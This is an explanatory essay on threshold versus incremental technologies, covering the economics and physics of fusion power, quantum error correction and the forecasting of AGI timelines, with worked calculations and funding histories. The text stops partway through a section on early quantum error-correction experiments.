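# Threshold technologies and technologies that pay off step by step: fusion, quantum computing and AI

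## What distinguishes a threshold technology from one that pays at each step

Some technologies attract paying customers while they are still weak and expensive, but others attract almost none until they work very well. Manufacturers of computer chips and solar panels found buyers for crude versions and spent part of the income on better ones. Fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, has received research money since the 1950s, but no fusion plant has yet sold electricity. Quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of very small physical systems, are in a similar position, because the uses that would best repay their cost need machines far more reliable than today's.

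A threshold technology has almost no buyers for its main product until performance passes a fixed level. An incremental technology earns revenue at each level of performance on the way to its long-term goal. The difference affects who pays for the research and how far to trust a promised completion date. It also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), where companies already sell products while aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work.

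### Buyers' willingness to pay

Threshold and incremental technologies differ in how the total sum that all possible buyers would pay for a product changes with its performance. For a threshold technology, the sum stays almost at zero as performance improves and then jumps, while for an incremental technology it rises gradually from an early point.

Whether a technology pays off at a threshold or step by step depends on how much buyers differ from one another. *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (Adner and Levinthal, 2001) simulates a market in which each buyer has two limits. The functionality threshold is the lowest performance that the buyer will consider at any price. The net utility threshold is the most that the buyer will pay for a product that just meets this minimum. Above the minimum, each further improvement adds value, but less than the one before.

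Every buyer in this model therefore has a threshold. Whether the whole market has one depends on where the buyers' thresholds lie, so it can vary even when the engineering is identical. For example, a hundred buyers might each be willing to pay $1,000 for a product that meets their minimum score on a scale from 1 to 100. If there is one minimum at each point on the scale, a product that scores 30 can earn $30,000 and one that scores 60 can earn $60,000, so there is income at every stage. If all the minimums are at 90, a product that scores 89 earns nothing and one that scores 90 earns $100,000.

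Most offices found the first xerographic copiers too complex and unreliable, but firms that made master plates for offset printing bought them for that specialised job. The machines satisfied ordinary offices only after long further development. Adner and Levinthal argue that early customers like these, with modest requirements and a high willingness to pay, may determine whether a firm can afford the development at all.

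Improvements to an incremental technology can stop bringing in more money before it reaches its long-term goal, if buyers are content with something less. Between 1992 and 1996 the computing power of a personal computer more than quadrupled, while the average price stayed at around $2,000. Competition forced manufacturers to keep improving machines that already satisfied most of their customers.

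### Physics, economics and permission

A threshold may come from physics, when a device cannot do its job below a certain level of performance. A bridge that reaches nine-tenths of the way across a river carries no traffic, whatever the toll. Fusion has physical thresholds because a power station must produce more energy than it consumes. Quantum computing has them too, because adding components makes a machine more reliable only if each component's error rate is already low enough.

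Economics can also set the threshold, when a device works but costs more than what people already use. Adner and Levinthal argue that a firm that already owns a substitute values a new product only for its improvement on that substitute, whereas a firm without one values the whole benefit. This makes electricity a hard market to enter. A kilowatt-hour from a fusion plant runs a refrigerator no better than one from a gas plant, so a newcomer has to come close to the going price, plus whatever premium buyers will pay for clean power. In *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI*, the science journalist Adam Becker (2025) wrote that some company would probably demonstrate net fusion power within five or ten years, but would still be a long way from selling power to the grid at a competitive price.

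The last source of thresholds is regulatory permission. A pharmacy may not sell a new medicine, however effective or inexpensive, until the manufacturer has satisfied a regulator that it is safe. Such thresholds vary by place. Adner and Levinthal give the example of electricity producers in California, who needed cleaner generating stations than producers in North Dakota did to obtain certification.

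Physical, economic and permission thresholds call for different remedies. A subsidy, or a rich customer with an unusual need, can get a product past an economic threshold. Neither can make a device work if it falls short of a physical threshold, though either can fund research that might. A regulator can raise or lower a permission threshold without any change in the device. A technology may also face all three in turn. A company that solves the physics of fusion will have no income from electricity until it has also dealt with cost and licensing.

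### A matter of degree, and of the goal

Few technologies fit either description perfectly. Many attract a few buyers at a low level of performance, gain hardly any more over a long stretch of improvement, and then gain many. The definition of a threshold technology therefore includes the phrase "almost no" buyers. It also refers to the main product, because a laboratory may sell instruments or consulting while developing something else.

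Whether a technology counts as a threshold technology also depends on the goal. Photocopying was a threshold technology for the general office while it was already earning money from printers. In 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility, a laboratory in California, set off a fusion reaction that released more energy than they had delivered to the fuel target. The result was a step towards a fusion power station, but it brought in no sales. However, the facility was already useful to the United States government, which had built it to study the physics of hydrogen bombs without exploding them.

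The same holds for quantum computers. The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) separates the goal of breaking widely used encryption from the more modest goal of doing one practical task more efficiently than any ordinary computer. The modest goal may bring early revenue, while codebreaking may be a long way off.

Investors and research agencies do not count as buyers here. Becker reported that investors had put more than $2 billion into fusion companies in two years, but they were paying for a share in a future product and did not need the present machine to do anything useful.

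### Receding timelines

According to an old joke, fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* (2026) describes an unsuccessful search for the joke's origin, but forecasts of that length are easy to find. In February 1968 the fusion researcher David J. Rose predicted that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprinted the forecast, which was originally headed "Power within 30 years".

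A receding timeline is a forecast arrival date that moves later as time passes, so that the goal stays about equally far off. When a forecast holds, the time remaining shrinks by one year every year. In the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away, the time remaining never shrinks, so the promised date moves one year later every year. In *Fusion power's future*, the plasma physicist Peter Turchi (2022) recalls from sixty years in the field that the reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, and twenty years away when they were twenty years old. At that rate, the promised date moves two years later every year.

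Turchi was recalling briefings. Shutaro Takeda, a researcher at Kyoto University, examined 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 and found a milder pattern. He told Gizmodo that scientists had put fusion 28.3 years away two decades before his 2023 review, and 17.8 years away at the time of it. The estimated wait shrank by about ten and a half years in twenty, so the expected arrival still moved later, from roughly 2031 to roughly 2041, about half as fast as in the joke. Takeda co-founded a fusion company and has an interest in an optimistic result, but his count is better evidence than anyone's memory for the period it covers. It leaves out the first three decades, when many of the promises that Turchi remembers were made. Individual companies still miss their dates. Helion, an American fusion firm, announced in 2021 that it would demonstrate net electricity by 2024, and Becker found that the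 year had passed without it.

A technology whose predicted arrival keeps being postponed may still arrive. Turchi points out that engineers used to joke that electric rocket propulsion, like fusion, was always thirty years away, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it. He credits frequent, quick rounds of building and testing, which let the field measure progress by something other than the years already spent. Fusion experiments may be too large and expensive to build and test that way.

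Some experts decline to name a date. The National Academies committee noted that breaking a common form of encryption would take a quantum computer more than 100,000 times larger than the machines of 2018, with error rates about a hundred times lower. The committee thought one could attempt a forecast when extrapolating from existing devices to the product didn't span too many orders of magnitude, and that this gap was too wide.

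Predicted dates for AI have also receded. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years away, and Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' predictions from past predictions that had already failed.

### Reference classes

A forecaster who distrusts promised dates can look at what happened to similar projects. These past cases are called a reference class, and they supply a base rate, which is how often such projects succeeded and how long they took. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes learning the value of this comparison in the 1970s, when he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After a year of good progress, the members privately estimated how much longer they would need, and their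 answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own estimate had been in line with the others, how comparable teams had done. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

Kahneman calls the closeness of that match a fluke. His broader argument for the method is that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and the forecaster can then adjust for the particular case. Choosing the class well is difficult because any project belongs to many. A new fusion company is a fusion project, a start-up backed by private investors and a builder of power stations, and each of these classes has a different record of success. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that no standard account of what probability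 means escapes this difficulty. *Looking Outside*, an otherwise favourable account of the method in strategy+business, concedes that the difficulty is worst in practice for novel technologies, which have few obvious precedents.

The effect on a forecast can be large. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, defining AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He ignored how capable AI had become and based his estimate only on the history of other endeavours and the fact that researchers had been trying since 1956 without success. In the simplest version, the forecaster chooses a chance of 1/N for the first year of research. Each year of failure lowers the chance a little, so that after n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). The chance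 of success within the next m years is then m/(N + n + m − 1).

Davidson's forecast covered the next 16 years, after 64 years of failure. Changing only the starting odds, from 1 in 50 to 1 in 3,000, lowers the forecast chance of success from about 12 percent (16 ÷ 129) to about 0.5 percent (16 ÷ 3,079).

Davidson consulted four reference classes to choose that guess. Famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, would imply a chance of about 6 percent. Inventions that transformed work and society gave him an upper limit of 1 in 130, and the technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 gave another, of 1 in 100. The class he thought most relevant was ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. From the history of that class he drew an optimistic estimate of 1 in 50, a conservative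 one of 1 in 300 and a floor of 1 in 3,000, so a forecaster has to judge how to read a class as well as which class to use. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak. His percentages predate ChatGPT and are more useful as an illustration of the method than as current odds.

One possible way to classify a technology is by whether it earns money while it is still being developed. In *Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the Same Scale as OpenAI*, AI Impacts judged the fusion company and the AI company to be similar in size. OpenAI's revenue had risen dramatically since 2022, while Commonwealth was making no profit, so this test would put them in different classes.

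### What early sales supply

Sorting technologies by revenue makes little sense unless revenue affects whether and when they arrive, and there are reasons to think it does. Sales help fund the next round of research, and making goods for sale gives a manufacturer production experience. Customers test the product against their own needs. A company with its own income also has less need to promise dates to funders.

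In a virtuous cycle, sales of the current version of a technology pay for the research that produces the next. The National Academies committee attributed Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to such a cycle. It warned that without early commercial success, quantum computing would depend on governments continuing to increase their funding.

AI companies already have customers, and they spend the revenue, along with a great deal of investors' money, on more capable systems. This makes them more like chip makers than fusion laboratories. But today's products are not AGI, and there may or may not be a threshold between the two, so it is unclear whether the revenue is a good reason to expect that predicted dates for AGI won't keep slipping, as fusion's have.

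## Fusion: why no electricity is sold until several energy thresholds are passed

A fusion plant cannot sell electricity until it has passed several thresholds in turn. Its fuel has to become hot enough, and hold its heat long enough, to react. The reactions then have to release more energy than the heating system delivers, and the plant has to generate more electricity than its own equipment uses. Even then, the surplus has to be large enough to repay the cost of construction. Fusion researchers have made a lot of progress since the 1950s, but they have not reached the last threshold.

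### The Lawson criterion and the triple product

Most fusion machines burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus, the reaction releases energy and produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. The helium nucleus carries a fifth of the energy and, because it is electrically charged, can pass that energy on to the fuel around it. The neutron carries the other four-fifths out of the fuel. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse in useful numbers only at around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas in which electrons have separated from nuclei.

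In 1955 J. D. Lawson, working at Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, calculated what such a plasma needs in order to be useful. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extend his derivation to a plasma that leaks heat. In a steady plasma, the heat going in must equal the heat going out. Some of the incoming heat comes from the helium nuclei and the rest from outside. The plasma loses heat by radiating X-rays and by conduction to its surroundings. If it has density n and temperature T, each unit of volume holds 3nT of heat. The energy confinement time, τ, measures how well the plasma holds that heat: conduction carries it off at a rate of 3nT ÷ τ. Setting gains equal to losses gives

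nτ = 3T ÷ [(f + 1/Q) × RE/4 − C√T]

Here f is the fraction of the fusion energy that stays with the helium (one-fifth), E is the energy of one reaction, R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature, and C sets the strength of the X-ray losses. Q is the fusion power divided by the heating power. Strictly, the formula includes only the heating that the fuel absorbs, which is about nine-tenths of the heating delivered in machines that use magnets.

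The right-hand side depends only on temperature and on the Q the designer wants, so density and confinement time can substitute for each other. The Joint European Torus (JET), a magnetic machine in England, held a very thin plasma with a confinement time of about half a second. Laser experiments squeeze the fuel to an enormous density for about a tenth of a billionth of a second. Neither density nor confinement time can make up for too low a temperature, because below about 50 million degrees a deuterium-tritium plasma radiates away more heat than its helium nuclei supply, whatever its density.

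A plasma meets the Lawson criterion when its own helium nuclei replace all the heat it loses. Physicists say that it has ignited, and the outside heating can stop. To follow progress towards that point, they multiply density, temperature and confinement time into one number, the triple product. In the idealised case that Wurzel and Hsu calculate, a plasma at about 160 million degrees needs a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰ to reach a Q of 1 and 2.9 × 10²¹ to ignite, about six times as much. (The unit is particles per cubic metre, times thousands of electronvolts, times seconds.)

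A high triple product does not guarantee a high Q if the plasma is at the wrong temperature. In 1995, Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor reached the highest triple product of any tokamak, the doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber that most of the field has used. But at around 500 million degrees, its plasma was too hot to make full use of that triple product, and its Q was only 0.16. JET reached a Q of 0.63 two years later with a lower triple product.

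### From scientific gain to plant breakeven

At a Q of 1, which physicists call scientific breakeven, the reactions release as much power as the heating system delivers to the fuel. A plant at this level could not supply its own electricity, because the equipment that turns electricity into heating power wastes some of it, and the turbines waste much of the heat they receive.

Suppose a plant delivers 100 megawatts of heating to its plasma. If its heating equipment is 50 percent efficient, this takes 200 megawatts of electricity. The plant recovers the 100 megawatts as heat, along with 100 × Q megawatts from fusion. If it converts 40 percent of all that heat into electricity, it generates 40 × (Q + 1) megawatts. The share of its output that it must feed back is therefore 200 ÷ (40 × (Q + 1)), or 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 × (Q + 1)).

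| Scientific gain (Q) | Share of its electricity that the plant feeds back |
|---|---|
| 1 | 250% |
| 4 | 100% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 24 | 20% |
| 49 | 10% |

At scientific breakeven, a Q of 1, this plant would use two and a half times as much electricity as it generated. At a Q of 4 it would generate just enough to run itself, with none left to sell. Only at a Q of 24 would its own consumption fall to a tolerable fifth of its output. This is consistent with Wurzel and Hsu's judgement that a practical magnetic plant probably needs a Q of about 20 or more.

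The result depends on the two efficiencies. Lawson assumed that a plant would convert a third of its heat into useful energy and ignored losses in heating, which gave him a minimum gain of 2. With his one-third and the 50 percent heating efficiency used above, breakeven rises to a Q of 5, and the 20 percent share needs a Q of 29. The example leaves out the power used by pumps, magnet refrigeration and other plant equipment, so a real plant would need a somewhat higher Q. Engineers can lower the required Q by improving the equipment without changing the plasma, but no plausible improvement brings it down to 1.

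### The laser shots at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is still the only laboratory to have passed scientific breakeven. On 5 December 2022, its 192 laser beams delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, a Q of 1.54, according to OKdiario's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*.

The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver those 2.05, an efficiency of about 0.7 percent. A power plant that used the same lasers and converted heat to electricity at 40 percent efficiency would break even on electricity at a Q of about 365 (300 ÷ 2.05 ÷ 0.4, minus 1). The 300 is a round figure. Becker put the electricity at roughly 100 times the energy the lasers deliver, which would lower the required Q to about 250. On either figure, the December 2022 shot could have returned about 1 percent or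 less of the electricity it used.

The results have improved since. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists a Q of 1.89 in July 2023, 2.36 in February 2024 and 4.13 in April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser light released 8.6 megajoules. The first and last of these shots used nearly the same laser energy. Some of the improvement came from the capsule that holds the fuel. Its carbon shell contains a little tungsten to shield the fuel from early heating. The laboratory replaced a tungsten layer that had sharp edges with one whose concentration rises and falls gradually, so that less of the shell mixes into the fuel. Shots with the new capsule produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the nearest comparable shot with the old one. A Russian news report on that work, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза*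 (2026), still gives 8.6 megajoules as the record.

A Q of 4.13 is about one-ninetieth of what a plant with those lasers would need. The gap is this large partly because NIF was built for weapons research, where the electricity bill hardly matters. With lasers that were 10 percent efficient, breakeven would fall to a Q of 24, and a plant that fed back a fifth of its output would need 124. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical laser plant would need about 100 or more. Inertia Enterprises (2026), which has raised $450 million to commercialise NIF's approach, is working with the laboratory on the laser diodes and mass-produced targets that such a plant would need.

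A laser fusion power plant would also have to fire 5 to 20 times a second, according to OKdiario. NIF achieved its tenth shot with a Q above 1 by October 2025, nearly three years after its first. Ten shots a second at NIF's record yield would release 86 megawatts of heat, far too little for a commercial power station.

### From surplus electricity to a competitive price

No fusion machine has generated electricity, because none built so far can turn the energy of neutrons into power. A deuterium-tritium plant would need a blanket, a thick layer around the plasma that absorbs the neutrons and heats a fluid to drive a turbine. The plant would also have to make its own tritium, which is very rare in nature. Becker reported that nobody had built a full-scale blanket and that no facility existed for testing how materials withstand years of neutrons from a reactor.

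Work on the materials and fuel systems for a fusion plant started late. In *Retrospective of the ARPA-E BETHE-GAMOW-Era Fusion Programs and Project Cohorts*, Hsu, Handley and colleagues (2025), who had worked at ARPA-E, recall that these were far less mature than the plasma physics around 2019. ARPA-E, a US agency that funds early energy research, wanted the first plant ready for the grid to cost less than $2 billion and less than $5 per watt to build. A plant exactly at both limits would produce 400 megawatts. ARPA-E assumed that manufacturers would already have built the fusion equipment ten times, so earlier plants could cost more.

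Fuel is a small part of the cost of fusion power, so the price of the electricity depends mainly on what the plant cost to build and how many hours a year it runs. A plant that closes for months while engineers replace walls damaged by neutrons has to recover the same construction cost from fewer hours of sales. Fusion must also compete with sources that are getting cheaper, especially solar power.

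### Progress that earned nothing

Fusion has been slow to reach the market, but the physics advanced quickly. Wurzel and Hsu list a triple product of 2.0 × 10¹⁶ for the Soviet T-3 tokamak in 1969 and 7.9 × 10²⁰ for the Princeton machine in 1995. That is an almost 40,000-fold increase in 26 years, or a doubling about every twenty months, slightly faster than the two years usually quoted for Moore's law.

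A chip maker could sell the chips from each doubling, but no fusion machine on that curve produced electricity for sale. Governments paid for each machine, and building the next one depended on their willingness to pay again.

No tokamak has beaten the 1995 record in the three decades since. The next step needed a much larger machine, and the previous machines had earned no income to help pay for it. That machine became ITER, an international project in southern France. JET later set records for the total energy released in one experiment, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023, but those experiments were meant to sustain long pulses and prepare for ITER, and their Q was below 0.4.

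### The 1976 plan and the money that followed

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, a plan that estimated when a demonstration power plant could start operating under five levels of funding. The highest level would have multiplied annual spending several times within a few years and put the plant into operation by 1990. The next three levels, each cheaper than the last, gave dates of 1993, 1998 and 2005. At the lowest level, with funding held roughly steady, the planners thought a practical fusion plant might never be built.

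Congress at first seemed to want one of the faster schedules. A 1980 law set the goal of a demonstration plant by about the turn of the century and projected spending of about $20 billion over twenty years, or $1 billion a year. During that period, the annual budget for magnetic fusion peaked at about $470 million in 1984, less than half the projected average. By 1997 it had fallen to about $230 million, a cut of around two-thirds after inflation. The 2024 budget was about $790 million, roughly half the 1984 budget after inflation.

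Fusion advocates often reproduce a chart that compares these budgets with the plan's five curves and shows actual spending at or below the lowest. They argue that governments underfunded fusion and got the result the planners had predicted. Some scientists partly agree. Tammy Ma, one of NIF's leading researchers, told Becker that a worldwide effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could bring fusion power sooner, and that it would take more than ten years if funding followed its historical pattern.

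The other explanation is that fusion was harder than the planners thought, and the evidence comes from machines that were funded. Princeton's reactor, the flagship of the American programme, was meant to reach scientific breakeven, but its best Q was 0.28. NIF, funded from the nuclear weapons budget, opened in 2009 and took 13 years to achieve ignition. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that fusion machines since 1960 have typically needed 10 to 15 years from first operation to get close to their best performance. A plan that called for several intermediate machines and then a demonstration plant 14 years after publication did not allow enough time for that.

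Both readings can be partly right, and we can't test what a bigger budget in the 1980s would have achieved. Lack of money explains well why the United States never built a demonstration plant, which it never funded. It explains less well why fully funded experiments took so long to reach their intended performance. More money would probably have brought fusion power closer, but the 1990 date looks unrealistic with any budget.

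### Where the machines stand in late 2026

SPARC is the private project closest to scientific breakeven. It is a tokamak about 24 feet across that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is assembling in Massachusetts. ITER, which relies on much the same physics, is about 100 feet across. Commonwealth can build smaller because new superconducting magnets produce much stronger fields than older ones. In the company article *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) reported in August that Commonwealth had tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets. The company designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so the machine could fall well short of that and still pass breakeven, at Q = 1.

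SPARC's schedule has slipped. AI Impacts, writing some time after November 2023, expected the machine to be completed in 2025, and in May 2025 Becker reported 2026. In September 2026 the company's chief science officer, Brandon Sorbom, said that it was nearly complete and would switch on in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026). The date has moved two years in less than three, which is a modest delay by the standards of the field.

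If SPARC works, it will show that this design can reach scientific gain, but not that it can pass the later thresholds. It has no blanket, and it can run for only about 30 seconds at a time before heat threatens its magnets. Commonwealth plans to sell electricity from a successor, ARC, and to connect it to the Virginia grid in the early 2030s. ARC is designed to produce 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power and about 400 megawatts of net electricity, according to International Business Times Australia's *Hyundai Joins Bill Gates-Backed Fusion Startup Commonwealth Fusion Systems*. With the efficiencies in the worked example, that output implies a Q of about 44. A more efficient turbine would lower the required Q, but ARC will probably still need a much higher Q than SPARC's designers have promised to demonstrate.

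ITER's organisers expect to complete the machine around 2034, and Wurzel and Hsu expect its high-gain results in 2039. ITER is supposed to release ten times the power that heats its plasma, but it will generate no electricity, and Becker judged that a power plant based on its results could not operate before the 2050s. Its chief scientist, Alain Becoulet, told the Financial Times that no fusion plant will be connected to the grid within five to ten years, according to *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”* by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

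Helion's plans contradict him most directly. The company missed its 2024 target for net electricity but still aims to supply Microsoft with fusion power by 2028. It plans to recover electricity directly from the plasma's expansion, without needing a blanket. Helion has published too little for outside experts to judge whether this will work.

Pacific Fusion, which started with $900 million and compresses its fuel with huge pulses of electric current, has further to go. It broke ground on its research campus in Albuquerque in August 2026, according to the US nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2026), and expects net energy in the early 2030s.

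Several older companies have chosen designs that should be cheaper to build but start from much weaker plasmas. Readers can use Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 tables to compare these plasmas with the triple product that a deuterium-tritium plasma needs, under ideal conditions, for a Q of 1.

| Company | Machine | Best published triple product | Factor still needed for Q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak Energy | ST40 | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ (2022) | about 70 |
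| Zap Energy | FuZE | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ (2022) | about 400 |
| TAE Technologies | C-2W | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ (2021) | about 2,000 |
| General Fusion | PI3 | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ (2021) | about 2,400 |

General Fusion did not intend PI3 to reach high values, since the machine tests a plasma that later equipment would compress, and Zap's figure rests on an assumed confinement time. The large improvements still needed may be achievable, since tokamaks once improved by a far larger factor. But that took 26 years and government money, and these companies depend on investors who expect a return.

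### What fusion companies sell in the meantime

Hsu and colleagues put total private investment in fusion companies at about $1.5 billion around 2019. Commonwealth alone has now raised about $4 billion, including the $1 billion round that Proctor (2026) reported in July in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. The company estimates that it has received about 30 percent of all the money ever invested in the industry, which would make the total about $13 billion. Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to PitchBook figures that Antena 3 relayed.

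By comparison, the companies' sales are small. The new magnets are probably the most valuable thing they can make today, and Commonwealth has supplied some to a fusion experiment at the University of Wisconsin. But the main customers for these magnets are other fusion projects, so much of the income is investors' or governments' money passing from one fusion project to another. Some of the money goes to suppliers outside the field. In September 2026 Commonwealth placed a record order for superconducting tape with the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura, which is expanding its factory and earning money from fusion power years before any fusion company can.

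Other firms sell neutrons, which manufacturers can use to look inside metal parts and hospital suppliers can use to make radioactive isotopes for diagnosing and treating cancer. SHINE Technologies, a Wisconsin company, sells neutron testing and medical isotopes and describes fusion energy as the last stage of its plan. Its customers don't care how much electricity went into making the neutrons or isotopes they buy, so a machine with a Q far below 1 can make money. This incremental route into fusion is the best counterexample to the claim that fusion has nothing to sell before it produces electricity.

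Selling neutron sources may keep a fusion company in business, but improving them does not necessarily lead to a power plant. Compact sources commonly fire a beam of nuclei at a target instead of heating a whole plasma, and the beam slows down much faster than its nuclei fuse. Wurzel and Hsu point out that this makes a Q above 1 inherently difficult, though perhaps not impossible, for machines that rely on beams.

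Power contracts bring in even less at present. Google and the Italian energy company Eni have agreed to buy more than half of the output of Commonwealth's first ARC plant, according to ABC Money's *Hyundai Motor Commonwealth Fusion Investment* (2026). Customers normally pay under such contracts when the electricity arrives, so the agreements do not pay for SPARC, though they help persuade investors by showing that buyers exist at some price. The eventual payments would also be small compared with the money Commonwealth has already raised. If the two companies took 200 megawatts from a plant that ran 90 percent of the time, at a hypothetical $100 per megawatt-hour, they would pay about $160 million a year, or 4 percent of that total.

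Governments pay for some intermediate results directly. The Department of Energy's milestone programme, which pays companies after they reach agreed technical goals, began in 2023 with $46 million for eight firms, including Commonwealth, Zap Energy and Tokamak Energy. That is about 1 percent of what Commonwealth alone has raised. Hsu and colleagues put the federal money behind ARPA-E's fusion projects of 2018 to 2022 at $108 million. These payments let a few companies earn money from improving their machines before they can sell electricity, much as a chip maker earns money from each better chip. The payments would have to be many times larger to replace private investment.

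## Quantum computing: the error-correction threshold and the missing early applications

Quantum computing has a physical threshold, as fusion does, but engineers have already passed it. Since 2023 several teams have found that adding components to their machines makes stored quantum information more reliable. So far, few customers pay for the answers these machines calculate. A quantum computer also has to pass an economic threshold by beating ordinary computers on a problem that somebody will pay to solve.

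### Qubits and noise

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical systems such as single charged atoms or tiny superconducting circuits. A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and a group of qubits can be in a combination of all the values that the same number of bits could hold, so each extra qubit doubles the number of values.

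Measuring a quantum computer's qubits yields only one ordinary value, so the machine cannot read off every answer at once. A programmer has to arrange the calculation so that wrong answers tend to cancel and the right one is likely to appear. Researchers know how to do this for only some problems. The best known are factoring large numbers, which would break widely used encryption, and simulating molecules and materials.

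A bit that has drifted slightly away from 1 is still recognisably a 1, and the next circuit restores it. A qubit can hold any combination of 0 and 1, so a slightly wrong combination is also a valid state, and small errors build up. On the best current machines, an operation on two qubits goes wrong once in every 200 to 1,000 attempts. At one error per 1,000 operations, a calculation of 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 operations does so about once in 22,000 attempts. *Mind the gaps* (Eisert and Preskill, 2025) cites estimates that a broadly useful machine would need to perform about a trillion operations.

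Engineers can protect an ordinary bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1. In 1995 the mathematician Peter Shor got around both obstacles by spreading the information of one logical qubit across several physical qubits. Helper qubits repeatedly check whether small groups of neighbours agree with one another, without revealing the value they jointly store. A program called a decoder, running on an ordinary computer, then uses the disagreements to work out which errors most probably occurred.

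The extra qubits and checks used in error correction also introduce errors. If the physical error rate is above the error-correction threshold, a larger code adds errors faster than it removes them, so the logical qubit gets worse as it grows. Below the threshold, engineers can make a logical qubit as reliable as they like by adding physical qubits, provided errors on different qubits are largely independent.

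### The surface-code rule

The surface code is a leading method of error correction because it tolerates relatively high error rates and needs connections only between neighbouring qubits. It stores one logical qubit in a square grid with d qubits on each side, and d is called the code distance. A code of distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, so it takes at least (d + 1)/2 errors, in unlucky places, to corrupt the stored information. If each physical operation fails with probability p, the chance of that many errors shrinks as p is multiplied by itself (d + 1)/2 times. A larger grid also has more places where errors can combine. Eisert and Preskill give a rule, based on simulations, that includes both effects:

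logical error rate ≈ 0.1 × (p ÷ p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

Here p_th is the threshold, about 1 percent. The grid contains d² qubits that hold the information and d² − 1 helper qubits, about 2d² in total.

Suppose a designer wants a logical error rate of 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. The bracket, raised to its power, must then equal 10⁻¹¹. If p is 0.1 percent, the bracket is one-tenth and the power must be 11, which gives a distance of 21 and about 880 physical qubits per logical qubit. If p is 0.5 percent, the bracket is one-half and the power must be at least 36.5. The smallest odd distance that achieves this is 73, which takes about 10,700 physical qubits per logical qubit.

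| Physical error rate | Code distance needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 11 | 240 |
| 0.1% | 21 | 880 |
| 0.5% | 73 | 10,700 |
| 0.9% | 481 | 460,000 |
| 1% or more | none | no number is enough |

At exactly 1 percent the bracket equals one, and the logical error rate stays the same however large the grid. Above 1 percent, a larger grid raises the logical error rate. But a machine just below the threshold is hardly more practical than one above it, because it would need hundreds of thousands of physical qubits for each logical qubit.

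The threshold also varies from about 0.7 to 1.1 percent, depending on the type of noise and the decoder. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) found 0.7 to 0.8 percent in its simulations. With a threshold of 0.75 percent, a machine with a 0.1 percent error rate would need about 1,250 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 880, and one with a 0.5 percent error rate would need about 31,000 instead of 10,700.

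Eisert and Preskill estimate that running 1,000 logical qubits for 100 million steps would require a logical error rate of about 10⁻¹¹. With physical errors at 0.1 percent, that means a code distance of 19. Each logical qubit would take about 1,000 physical qubits, including those needed to operate on the stored information, so the whole machine would need about a million. The leading machines described in their survey have about a hundred.

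Better codes can reduce the number of physical qubits needed without any improvement in the qubits, much as better heating equipment reduces the Q that a fusion plant needs. One recent code stores 12 logical qubits in 144 physical ones, plus helper qubits. It requires connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a superconducting chip but easier in machines that can move individual atoms around.

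### Experiments below the threshold

In mid-2018, according to the National Academies, two-qubit operations on machines with at least five qubits still failed more than a few percent of the time. In an interview that autumn, MIT physicist William Oliver said he hoped someone would demonstrate the surface code on 17 to 49 superconducting qubits within five years (Vasconcelos 2020, *Quantum Computing @ MIT*). A distance-3 code needs 17 qubits, and a distance-5 code needs 49.

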